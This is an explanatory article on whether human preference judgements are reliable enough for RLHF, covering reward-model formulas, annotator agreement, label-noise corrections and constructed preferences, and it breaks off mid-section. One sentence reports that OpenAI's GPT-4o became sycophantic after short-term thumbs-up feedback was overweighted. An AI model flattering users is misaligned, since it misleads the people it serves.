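# When human preference data is reliable enough to train AI systems on

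## What preference-based training assumes about the people who judge

Preference-based training teaches an AI model from judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, after those models have learnt to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score for it, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

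A program can check whether a sum is right, but nobody has written one that measures whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind, so preference-based training gets those scores from people. People can't put the rule into words either, but most can compare two attempts and pick one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, says one of the core intuitions for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

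The rest of the training depends on which of two responses a person picks. If the same person would have picked the other response an hour later, or with the two swapped on the screen, it is unclear what the model learns from that choice. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how much it harms the finished model, and when developers would do better to train on something else.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

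In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different commercial model at his request. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets, and in it the fish vows to find new joys every day. Poem B has looser lines and a joke about a three-second memory. An annotator, a person who judges model responses for pay or as a volunteer, reads both and records which is better.

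Interfaces record preferences on different scales. Some offer five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points with no midpoint, so annotators with no preference still had to pick a side. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on such data first reduces each answer to two labels, "chosen" for one response and "rejected" for the other. This removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. The "chosen" label means only that the annotator rated a response above the alternative on the screen, so the response may still be bad.

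A large collection of these records goes into training a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and gives the response a single number. Nobody supplies the right numbers. Training finds numbers that fit the choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two poems, and the difference between them is the reward margin. Suppose the reward model gives poem A a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1. The margin is 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the margin matters. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%.

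Each choice then incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the sum of these penalties over the whole dataset. If three out of four judgements on this pair favour A, the pair's total penalty is lowest at a margin of about 1.1, where the formula gives a 75% probability of choosing A.

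In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The annotator is no longer involved, so the reward model's estimate of what she would have chosen replaces her judgment. Some methods leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes this approach, in which the model learns to make preferred responses more probable and dispreferred ones less probable.

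### What the procedure takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for checking preference data before refining the methods that use it. They find three assumptions in preference-based training: that each person has a preference about the responses, that the annotation task captures that preference, and that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

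Suppose annotators choose between two poems about a goldfish. A developer who trains on their choices assumes, first, that each annotator likes one poem better than the other. Second, the developer assumes that each choice reflects that preference rather than, say, a habit of choosing the poem on the left. Third, if 60 out of 100 annotators choose poem A, the developer has to assume that the 60% reflects something worth training towards, when it could also reflect two groups with different tastes in poetry.

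The third assumption has drawn much criticism so far. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to represent differing values instead of an average, hold that disagreement is often legitimate. They have proposed reward models for individual users and reward models that predict a spread of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these remedies still depend on the first two assumptions, because building a reward model of one person's tastes assumes that the person has tastes to fit.

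They consider the procedure a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. They worry about judgements of political neutrality, harm or emotional support, where a person may never have formed a settled view.

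Lambert traces the difficulty further back, to a 1947 theorem in economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify reducing preferences to one score, although essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, change with the framing of the question, and can be circular when the choices are complex.

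That verdict is too harsh, at least for reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula does not require anyone to be perfectly consistent. At a margin of 1, it predicts that 27 choices in 100 will go the other way. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But the reward model fits all 27 of those choices the same way, whatever their cause. Some may come from people who weighed the poems differently that day, and others from people who did not care or had misread the instructions.

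### Settled views, improvised ones and none at all

A *stable preference* is one that a person would express again at another time, with the options in another order, and under equivalent wording. Someone who drinks her coffee without sugar will say so on Monday and on Friday, whether the waiter asks "with or without?" or "without or with?".

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, a man who has never thought about wallpaper might choose the paler of two samples for his hallway because it looks bright in the shop. If the shop assistant had just mentioned scuff marks, he would have chosen the patterned one. Both considerations are real, and he would defend either choice if pressed. Ghafouri and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for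 AI responses. A chatbot gave a balanced reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same annotator scored the identical reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem fair-minded or evasive, depending on which thought comes first.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter and nothing to form one from. For example, a passer-by might tell a pollster that the county drainage board is doing "fairly well" because it seems rude to admit he has never heard of it. In PRISM, one annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

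A *measurement artefact* is an answer that the task or the interface produces. A diner who fills in a restaurant's feedback card with a row of ones, thinking that 1 is the top mark, produces an artefact. An annotator who always picks the left-hand option produces a series of them. In the PRISM example, a chatbot merely repeated the user's sentence back. One annotator gave this failure a 1, which is about right, and also a 47, which suggests she had not read it.

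The term *unformed preference* can cover both constructed preferences and non-attitudes, since in both cases the person had no settled preference before being asked. It does not cover artefacts, where the person may have a settled preference that the question fails to record. The diner may have loved the meal, and a clearer card would have shown that.

Telling these apart in real data takes judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap strongly, and they decide between the two by whether the content gave the annotator anything to weigh. They think a question about a celebrity's character does, but a greeting does not. The label therefore depends partly on the researchers' idea of what a person could reasonably care about. A slip of the hand could also have produced the 10 for "Hello" just as well.

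### Repeating an answer and measuring the right thing

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid.

Annotators can be consistent without judging what the developer wants to know. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as "actionable". The annotator who reads it as "informative" may give the same verdict next month. She may also answer consistently on a *framing pair*, two wordings of the same item that should get the same answer if the preference is stable. But if the developer wanted to know which reply would comfort a grieving user, her answers reliably record which reply is more informative instead. Repeating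 the questions won't reveal this mismatch, so someone has to ask her what she took the word to mean, or compare how different groups of annotators respond item by item.

Reliability can mean two things that are easy to confuse. *Retest agreement* is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same comparison on two occasions. *Agreement between annotators* is how often different people give the same answer to the same comparison.

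Suppose that 100 annotators compare a brief reply with a long one, and 70 choose the brief one. If they all have firm tastes, the same 70 would choose it again next month, so retest agreement is 100%, although two annotators picked at random agree only about 58% of the time. If instead nobody has a firm taste, and each annotator chooses the brief reply with a probability of 70% on every occasion, two annotators still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but each annotator also agrees with her own earlier answer only 58% of the time. Both datasets show 70 choices against 30, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits both with a margin of about 0.85, so a developer who asks each annotator only once can't tell which group she has hired.

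Annotators can also agree with each other without being consistent themselves. Suppose they compare the same two replies in two sessions, with the brief reply on the left for everyone in the first session and on the right in the second. If they are all tired enough to click left every time, they will agree unanimously within each session, but each will reverse their own choice between sessions.

The level of agreement between annotators does not prove whether their preferences are stable. Retest agreement is more direct evidence, but developers seldom have it. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and one other dataset for their study because the more widely used ones lack the repeated items and varied wordings needed to test stability.

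### Where laboratories still use human comparisons

How much these assumptions matter in practice depends on how much human comparison data still goes into current models, and companies publish little about that. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

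The 2026 documents do show that developers still train on people's preferences. Google (2026), in its public summary of training content for Gemini, lists "human-preference data" among the materials for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains almost the same sentence, so the wording is probably standard and no guide to how much of this data Google uses. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", but does not separate people's judgements from those of AI systems.

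xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which the same company published under its newer name, repeats the phrase. A human reward signal may be a comparison, but it may also be a score or a thumbs-up.

OpenAI is the least explicit. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), it said that it trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had given short-term feedback too much weight in one update. For GPT-5.5, it lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and to follow the company's written policies, but does not mention human comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds user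 interactions, synthetic data and work by experienced professionals. These descriptions are short and general and don't rule out human comparisons, so OpenAI may still use them.

Other training signals have replaced human preferences where a response can be checked. In mathematics and programming, developers can use a *verifiable reward*, a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a test or a final answer is correct. They can also create comparisons without human judges by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" with one that ignores it. For vaguer qualities, some use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score a response. Cost is another reason to use alternatives to human preference data. Lambert puts a smaller contract for this data at around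 $500,000, with much of the early batches wasted, and says that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

Human annotators are now left mostly with work that has no right answer. Lambert writes that developers use preferences when no such answer exists. Ghafouri and colleagues write that preference-based supervision is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They expect many annotators to have no settled view on, among other things, what counts as harmful.

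## The view that unstable answers are noise, which more data averages out

An annotator who changes her answer may still have a preference. She may like the rhyming goldfish poem slightly better, but choose the other one afternoon because she is tired and enjoys its joke. Most of the mathematics behind preference-based training treats a changed answer as an error around a real preference. If that is right, developers can deal with unstable answers by collecting more answers or by making better statistical use of the ones they have. In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen defended voters' changeable answers to opinion surveys on similar grounds.

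### A real preference with random variation

The idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone discussed people who judge which of two handwriting specimens is better. The same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes on that person fluctuates. The economist Daniel McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone and others to build a practical method for studying choices between distinct alternatives. Economists call the models used in this method *random utility* models.

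In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value to the person, plus a random amount that changes every time she chooses. She picks the option with the higher total. Suppose poem A's fixed value is 1.1 higher than poem B's. She usually picks A, but she picks B when B's random amount exceeds A's by more than 1.1. If the random amounts follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance that she picks A is exactly what the Bradley–Terry formula gives, which is 75% for a gap of 1.1. The reward model's scores are then estimates of the fixed values.

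*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states this assumption explicitly for RLHF: every annotator has a reward function, each recorded answer is one sample from it, and the samples are noisier when the two responses being compared have similar rewards.

On this view, a 75% preference for A is weak but usable, and the annotator's inconsistency helps measure its strength. If she always chose the better poem, her choices wouldn't show whether she liked it slightly or vastly more, and the formula would fit the data best with an infinite margin.

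However, the choices measure a preference only relative to the noise. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, where people judged B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B equally often. But the gap in quality between B and C was one and a half times the gap between A and B, because people's impressions of the better specimens varied more. Similarly, a distracted annotator will produce smaller reward margins than an attentive one with the same tastes.

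### How accurate one answer is

If answers are noisy readings of a preference, retest agreement reveals how noisy. Let p be the probability that a single answer matches the annotator's real preference, and suppose that p is the same for every comparison and that her errors on two occasions are independent. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times, with probability p², or wrong both times, with probability (1−p)². Retest agreement is therefore

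r = p² + (1−p)²

and solving for p, taking the solution above one half, gives

p = (1 + √(2r−1)) / 2

If annotators repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time, each answer is right 80% of the time, even though 68% looks poor next to the 50% that coin flips would score. To get this figure, take 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so p = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80.

The majority of several such answers is more likely to be right than a single one. If five independent answers each have an 80% chance of being right, all five are right 33% of the time, exactly four 41% and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. With nine answers, it is right 98% of the time.

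This argument depends heavily on the assumption that every comparison has the same error rate. Suppose annotators have firm preferences on half the comparisons and flip a coin on the rest. Their retest agreement is 75%, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 85% and a five-answer majority that is right 97.5% of the time. In fact, the majority is always right on the half where annotators have firm preferences. On the other half, its answer is random, and there is no preference for it to match.

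Memory can also inflate the estimate, because an annotator who remembers her earlier mistake may repeat it. If retest agreement falls below 50%, the formula has no solution. Independent errors can produce that result only by chance, so something in the task, such as a swap in the display order, must be reversing people's answers.

### Published agreement between annotators

Retests are rare, so most published figures measure agreement between annotators. The same formula converts these figures into an accuracy, but only if all the annotators share one preference on each comparison, so that every disagreement comes from an error.

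The best-known agreement figures are now old. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for an early summarisation dataset and 73% for early data on general instructions. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives a usual range of 60–75% and reports an average of 74% between pairs of annotators on a mostly Chinese dataset.

Quan's estimate that at least 25% of the labels in such data are noise is too high under the noise view's own assumptions. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time will disagree on about 25% of comparisons, because an error by either one can cause a disagreement. Agreement of 75% therefore implies a label error rate of about 15%, and agreement of 60% implies about 28%.

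Wu (2026) found lower agreement in *Aligning to Illusions*, which asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. If the old and new labels are equally accurate, about a third of each set are wrong. Shen and colleagues note that agreement falls as the two responses become more similar in quality, so developers who compare two good answers from a modern model should probably expect agreement towards the lower end of these figures.

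### When some answers are coin flips

The noise view can even allow for answers with no preference behind them. Let P be the share of judgements that would favour response A if everyone answered from a real preference, and suppose that a share u of judgements are fair coin flips instead. The share that favours A in the data is then

(1−u) · P + u/2

Suppose P, the share of real preferences for A, is 80%, and half the judgements are coin flips. A then gets 80% of one half and 50% of the other, or 65% overall. The reward margin that fits these choices drops from 1.39 to 0.62, but A still wins. Any response with more than half of the real preferences also gets more than half of the recorded ones, unless every judgement is a coin flip. If the share of coin flips, u, is the same for every pair, the pairs also stay in order from the narrowest preference to the widest.

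The margins shrink by different factors, though. If half the judgements are random, a preference of 60% becomes 55% and its margin falls by half, from 0.41 to 0.20. A preference of 99% becomes 74.5%, and its margin falls from 4.6 to 1.1. A developer who doubled all the scores would restore the first margin but leave the second far too small.

Coin flips also make data more expensive. With 100 judgements of a pair, the observed share typically misses the true one by about 5 percentage points, and this error halves each time the number of judgements quadruples. A 60% preference normally stands 10 points clear of an even split. When half the judgements are coin flips it stands only 5 points clear, so the developer needs four times as many judgements to see it equally well. In general the number of labels needed grows as

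1 / (1−u)²

which is about 1.6 times as many when a fifth of the judgements are coin flips and 25 times as many when four fifths are. This holds for close calls. A lopsided pair suffers a larger proportional increase, but it needed few labels to begin with.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same growth for a simplified class of language models. If each label has a probability ε of being reversed, their method needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels. When a share u of the labels are coin flips, half of those come out wrong, so ε is u/2 and the factor is again 1/(1−u)². By this measure, 100,000 judgements of which half are coin flips are about as useful as 25,000 clean ones.

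Developers seldom collect that many judgements of one pair, and on this view they don't need to. A reward model learns from features that many pairs share. If annotators generally prefer clear explanations, wrong labels will tend to cancel out across thousands of pairs in which one response is clearer.

Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels in four public datasets, then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on comparisons outside the training data. They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

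That description overstates the models' resilience at the bottom of the range. If the best accuracy was, say, 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means scoring 55%, barely better than the 50% a reward model would get by guessing at random. At the top of the range, the same calculation gives 67%, which does show resilience. The models' predicted probabilities also drifted towards 50%, as the coin-flip formula implies. Reversing 30% of labels is equivalent to replacing 60% of them with coin flips, which turns an 80% preference into a 62% one.

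In newer experiments, Wu also found that randomly swapping labels barely changed accuracy at first, while the average reward margin halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were swapped. Under the formula, the margin for close calls should halve when a quarter of the labels are swapped, so the result fits the noise view quite well.

### Correcting the training penalty

Instead of buying four times as many labels, which is expensive, developers can adjust the training to allow for errors. One simple adjustment is label smoothing, which trains the reward model to predict, for example, a 90% chance that the chosen response is better, rather than certainty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that smoothing reduced the damage from noisy preferences, and that the 20% of the data with the weakest preferences made reward models noticeably worse.

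Chowdhury and colleagues showed that smoothing leaves a bias, and proposed a correction that removes it on average. They assume that chance reverses every label with the same probability ε, which is below one half. For each comparison, they calculate the ordinary penalty for the recorded label and the penalty for its opposite, then combine them:

corrected penalty = [(1−ε) × penalty for recorded label − ε × penalty for opposite label] / (1−2ε)

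At a margin of 1 in favour of poem A, the ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalty is about −0.02 for a label of A and about 1.65 for a label of B. The figure for A is (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6.

Suppose A really is the better poem. The dataset records A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as a clean label would give. Without the correction, the average is 0.51, and training produces margins that are too small.

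The correction makes every training step larger, including the steps in the wrong direction, without identifying which labels are wrong. It relies on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that at a flip rate of 50% the correction's denominator reaches zero and no learning is possible. The guide puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. The older agreement figures imply rates of 14% to 28%, so the guide's upper limit looks low.

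Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true scores. They reversed 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. Ordinary direct training on these comparisons reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, and the smoothed version reached 0.83. The corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

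The experiment suited the method because the errors were random by design and the researchers knew the rate. With real annotators, a developer has to estimate the rate by trial and error, and some comparisons are surely easier to get wrong than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors whose probability depends on the comparison. Ordinary direct training deteriorated quickly, and methods that assume a uniform flip rate did only moderately well. The best method learned a separate flip probability for each comparison from features such as length. Someone who holds the noise view can reasonably take this as a reason to build better noise models.

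### Estimating who is reliable

Annotators differ from one another too. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each observer's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons of AI responses.

The method assumes that every comparison has a true answer, which can be A, B or a tie. It describes each annotator with a table that shows, for each possible true answer, how likely she is to give each response. For example, an annotator who dislikes committing herself will have a high probability of answering "tie" even when A is better.

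Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so the calculation alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the true answer to each comparison from the annotators' current tables. At the outset, a simple majority vote can stand in for this estimate.
2. It updates each annotator's table by counting how often she gave each answer when the estimated true answer was A, B or a tie.

The updated tables lead to better estimates of the true answers, which lead to better tables, and the calculation stops when neither changes much. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, although the final result may not be the best possible fit.

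The first step can overrule a majority. Suppose there are no ties, and A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone answers. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct. The odds are four to one in favour of A, so the method gives A an 80% probability even though B won the vote.

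Huang and colleagues used this method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They scored each annotator by her chance of giving the right answer, averaged over the three possible truths (A, B or a tie). The mean score was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2, where random guessing would score 0.33. The HelpSteer2 figure is hard to interpret because that dataset does not identify its annotators, so they had to treat everyone who gave the first answer to any comparison as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on.

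They then trained language models on the estimated answers and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, this raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the comparisons on which annotators felt least confident took very little work and raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. A Qwen model did slightly worse with the full method, at 77.1% against 78.2%, though it improved on other tests.

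The reliability estimates also classed more comparisons as ties rather than preferences. In MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29%, and Huang and colleagues left these ties out of the training. In HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Some of the ties may be pairs of equally good responses, and others may be pairs on which the annotators had no view, but the method cannot separate the two.

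### Errors that more data does not remove

All these calculations assume that errors are independent and have no common direction. Suppose that annotators would prefer a brief reply on reflection, but 60% of them, in a hurry, choose a long one because it looks thorough. A majority of five is then right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time, so collecting more answers makes the wrong result more likely. Dawid and Skene's method would not help either, because it would rate the careful minority as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority.

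The same problem affects people with unusual tastes. An annotator who firmly and repeatedly prefers brief replies looks error-prone if most of her colleagues prefer long ones.

Developers can prevent some shared errors from biasing the data. If the software shows each pair in random order, an annotator who always clicks left produces random labels, which cost money but favour neither response. For other habits, such as preferring longer responses, developers can add a term to the model and estimate the habit's effect. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models can be extended in this way, with separate settings for each annotator and each item, and regard such extensions as the strongest defence of standard practice.

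Developers can only randomise or model biases they have thought of. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also tended to judge more leniently. Averaging in more of their answers would make the result more lenient.

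## The view that many judgements are not preferences and must be tested first

Proponents of the noise view assume that an annotator has a preference and explain why their answers vary around it. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the preference exists, and hold that this question comes logically before the ones most researchers study. Before deciding how to combine the answers of annotators who split evenly on a comparison, a developer should find out whether they hold different values or had no view and guessed.

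In the usual mathematics, an annotator's preference on an item x has two possible values, 1 if she prefers response A and 0 if she prefers B. Ghafouri and colleagues add a third value, ∅, for no preference. The developer never sees the preference itself, only her response r(x, c), where c stands for the conditions under which she answered, such as the time, the wording and the display order. If she has a preference, r should stay the same under almost any c that leaves the question unchanged. If she has none, r is whatever she produced to finish the task. A single response of "A" fits both cases, so the developer has to ask again under a different c.

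Proponents of this view want developers to test judgements before working on better algorithms, or at least alongside that work, but not to abandon RLHF. The logical point alone doesn't settle whether testing is worth the effort, which depends on how many answers fail and how much harm those answers do. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out unstable answers produces a better reward model.

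### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Much of their case comes from older research on how people make decisions. One of the clearest experiments involves two bets. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 for the safe bet (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2).

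In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

Anyone who ranks the two bets consistently should put the higher price on the one he would rather play. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then asked more for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Indifference does not explain this, because students who chose the safe bet reported about equally strong preferences whether they went on to reverse them or not (averages of 3.10 and 3.06, respectively, on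 a four-point scale).

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether one real preference plus random error could produce these results. Let p be the probability that a student really prefers the safe bet, r the probability that he makes a mistake when choosing, and s the probability that he puts the two prices in the wrong order. The chance that he chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher is then

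p(1−r)s + (1−p)r(1−s)

The first term covers a student who prefers the safe bet and gets only the prices wrong, and the second covers one who prefers the long shot and gets only the choice wrong. Similar expressions cover the other three outcomes, and together they can be solved for p(1−p). The students' answers give about 0.29, which is impossible because p(1−p) is never more than 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, but then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, and they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the results.

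Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that the students worked out the two answers differently. A price is a sum of money, so a student naming one starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to allow for the odds. Most people lower it too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, where $4 is already nearly right, but it leaves the long shot overpriced. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with more varied bets, the amounts to win affected the students' prices but not their choices, and the amounts to lose affected their choices but not their prices.

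For a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic recruited 14 students to play for real money with a roulette wheel, and asked them each question three times. They also released part of an interview with one student who had faced almost the same two bets, with points instead of dollars. He chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

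Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. At his own prices, he would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem and considered changing an answer, but he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet and that a price of 399 for the long shot would not be genuine.

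He made the same choice every time he was retested. A developer who collected only comparisons would conclude that he had a stable preference for the safe bet, while one who collected only prices would conclude that he had one for the long shot. Repeating a single question can't reveal this kind of instability.

The experiment is less direct evidence about AI annotation than it may seem. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as a reversal between choices and numerical ratings, but Lichtenstein and Slovic compared choices with prices, and had found earlier that ratings of how attractive a bet is tend to follow the same pattern as choices. So annotators who score responses may rank them much as annotators who compare them do.

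### Answers that depend on wording, or on politeness

Wording alone can change an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although both phrases give the same information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described such *framing effects* in a 1981 article, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*.

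Slovic argued in 1995 that people do not already have a complete ranking of their options when they are asked to choose, and Payne, Bettman and Johnson wrote in 1993 that people build preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, an annotator might compare two replies to a man whose brother has asked him for a loan. One warns him to put the terms in writing, and the other is mostly about how to keep the friendship. The warning may seem wise to her if she has just judged replies to several questions about fraud, but cold if those questions were about family quarrels. She could give good reasons for either judgement, and neither would be a mistake.

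Other answers have no such reasons behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues base their account of these answers on Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher who wrote in 1991 that people without an opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the spread of answers changes greatly. Well-informed people also answer without an opinion on questions they have never considered.

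Annotators have an even stronger reason to answer, because answering is their job, and some interfaces don't let them say they have no preference.

### Four kinds of answer and what to do with each

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences, which are mostly stable. They separate these categories because each needs a different response from the developer.

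| Category | What marks it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The answer changes when the same item comes up again, and the item offers little to prefer | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer changes with the wording, or with whichever aspect stands out | Improve the question, and treat existing answers with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The answer makes no sense for the content, or groups of annotators read the criterion differently | Repair the task or screen the annotators |
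| Genuine preference | The answer holds over time and across wordings, predicts real choices and fits the person's related views | Train on the answer, with methods that allow for differing values |

Handling unstable answers the wrong way can waste money or destroy information. Suppose a third of the answers in a dataset on emotional support change on a retest. If the annotators had no view, rewording the question won't recover one, and buying more answers will only add noise. If they were weighing warmth against practical advice and balanced them differently each time, deleting their answers discards evidence about what people value in such a reply. A question about just one of those qualities might have got a steady answer. If half of the annotators thought the highest score meant "worst", the developer needs clearer instructions.

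### A steady answer to a different question

One kind of measurement artefact passes every consistency test. Suppose 100 annotators must choose the more helpful of two replies to a widow who has asked how to get through the first month. Reply A lists the paperwork and the organisations that can help, and reply B mostly offers sympathy. Sixty take "helpful" to mean "informative" and choose A, while the other 40 take it to mean "emotionally supportive" and choose B.

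All 100 annotators make the same choice when they are retested and when the display order is swapped. They also make the same choice when the question is reworded as "Which reply assists the user more effectively?", because each annotator interprets the new wording as she did the old. The 60 keep choosing information on similar items, and the 40 keep choosing sympathy.

These judgements pass every test of consistency, and in a sense they are genuine preferences, but they concern two different qualities. All 100 annotators might agree that A is more informative and B is kinder, in which case they don't disagree about the replies. The Bradley–Terry formula would still turn the 60–40 split into a reward margin of 0.41 in favour of A. That margin reflects how many annotators read the word each way. Training a separate reward model for each annotator would not help, because it would treat different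 uses of the word as different preferences.

In psychological testing, a question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in every group of people who answer it. Researchers look for failures with differential item functioning analysis, which compares people from different groups who are alike on the quality the whole test measures, and identifies the questions they answer differently.

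To use this method, the developer needs to know which groups to compare. It could find the problem if, say, most of the 60 were nurses and most of the 40 were not. If the split between the two readings doesn't match any recorded grouping, the developer has to interview annotators instead. Adding a definition to the instructions may not be enough, because a definition such as "assists the user" is just as ambiguous. Asking separately which reply is more informative and which is more comforting would remove most of the ambiguity in this case.

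### Whether a richer noise model could absorb all this

Someone who holds the noise view can reply that a model with separate settings for each annotator and item already covers such patterns. It might look like this:

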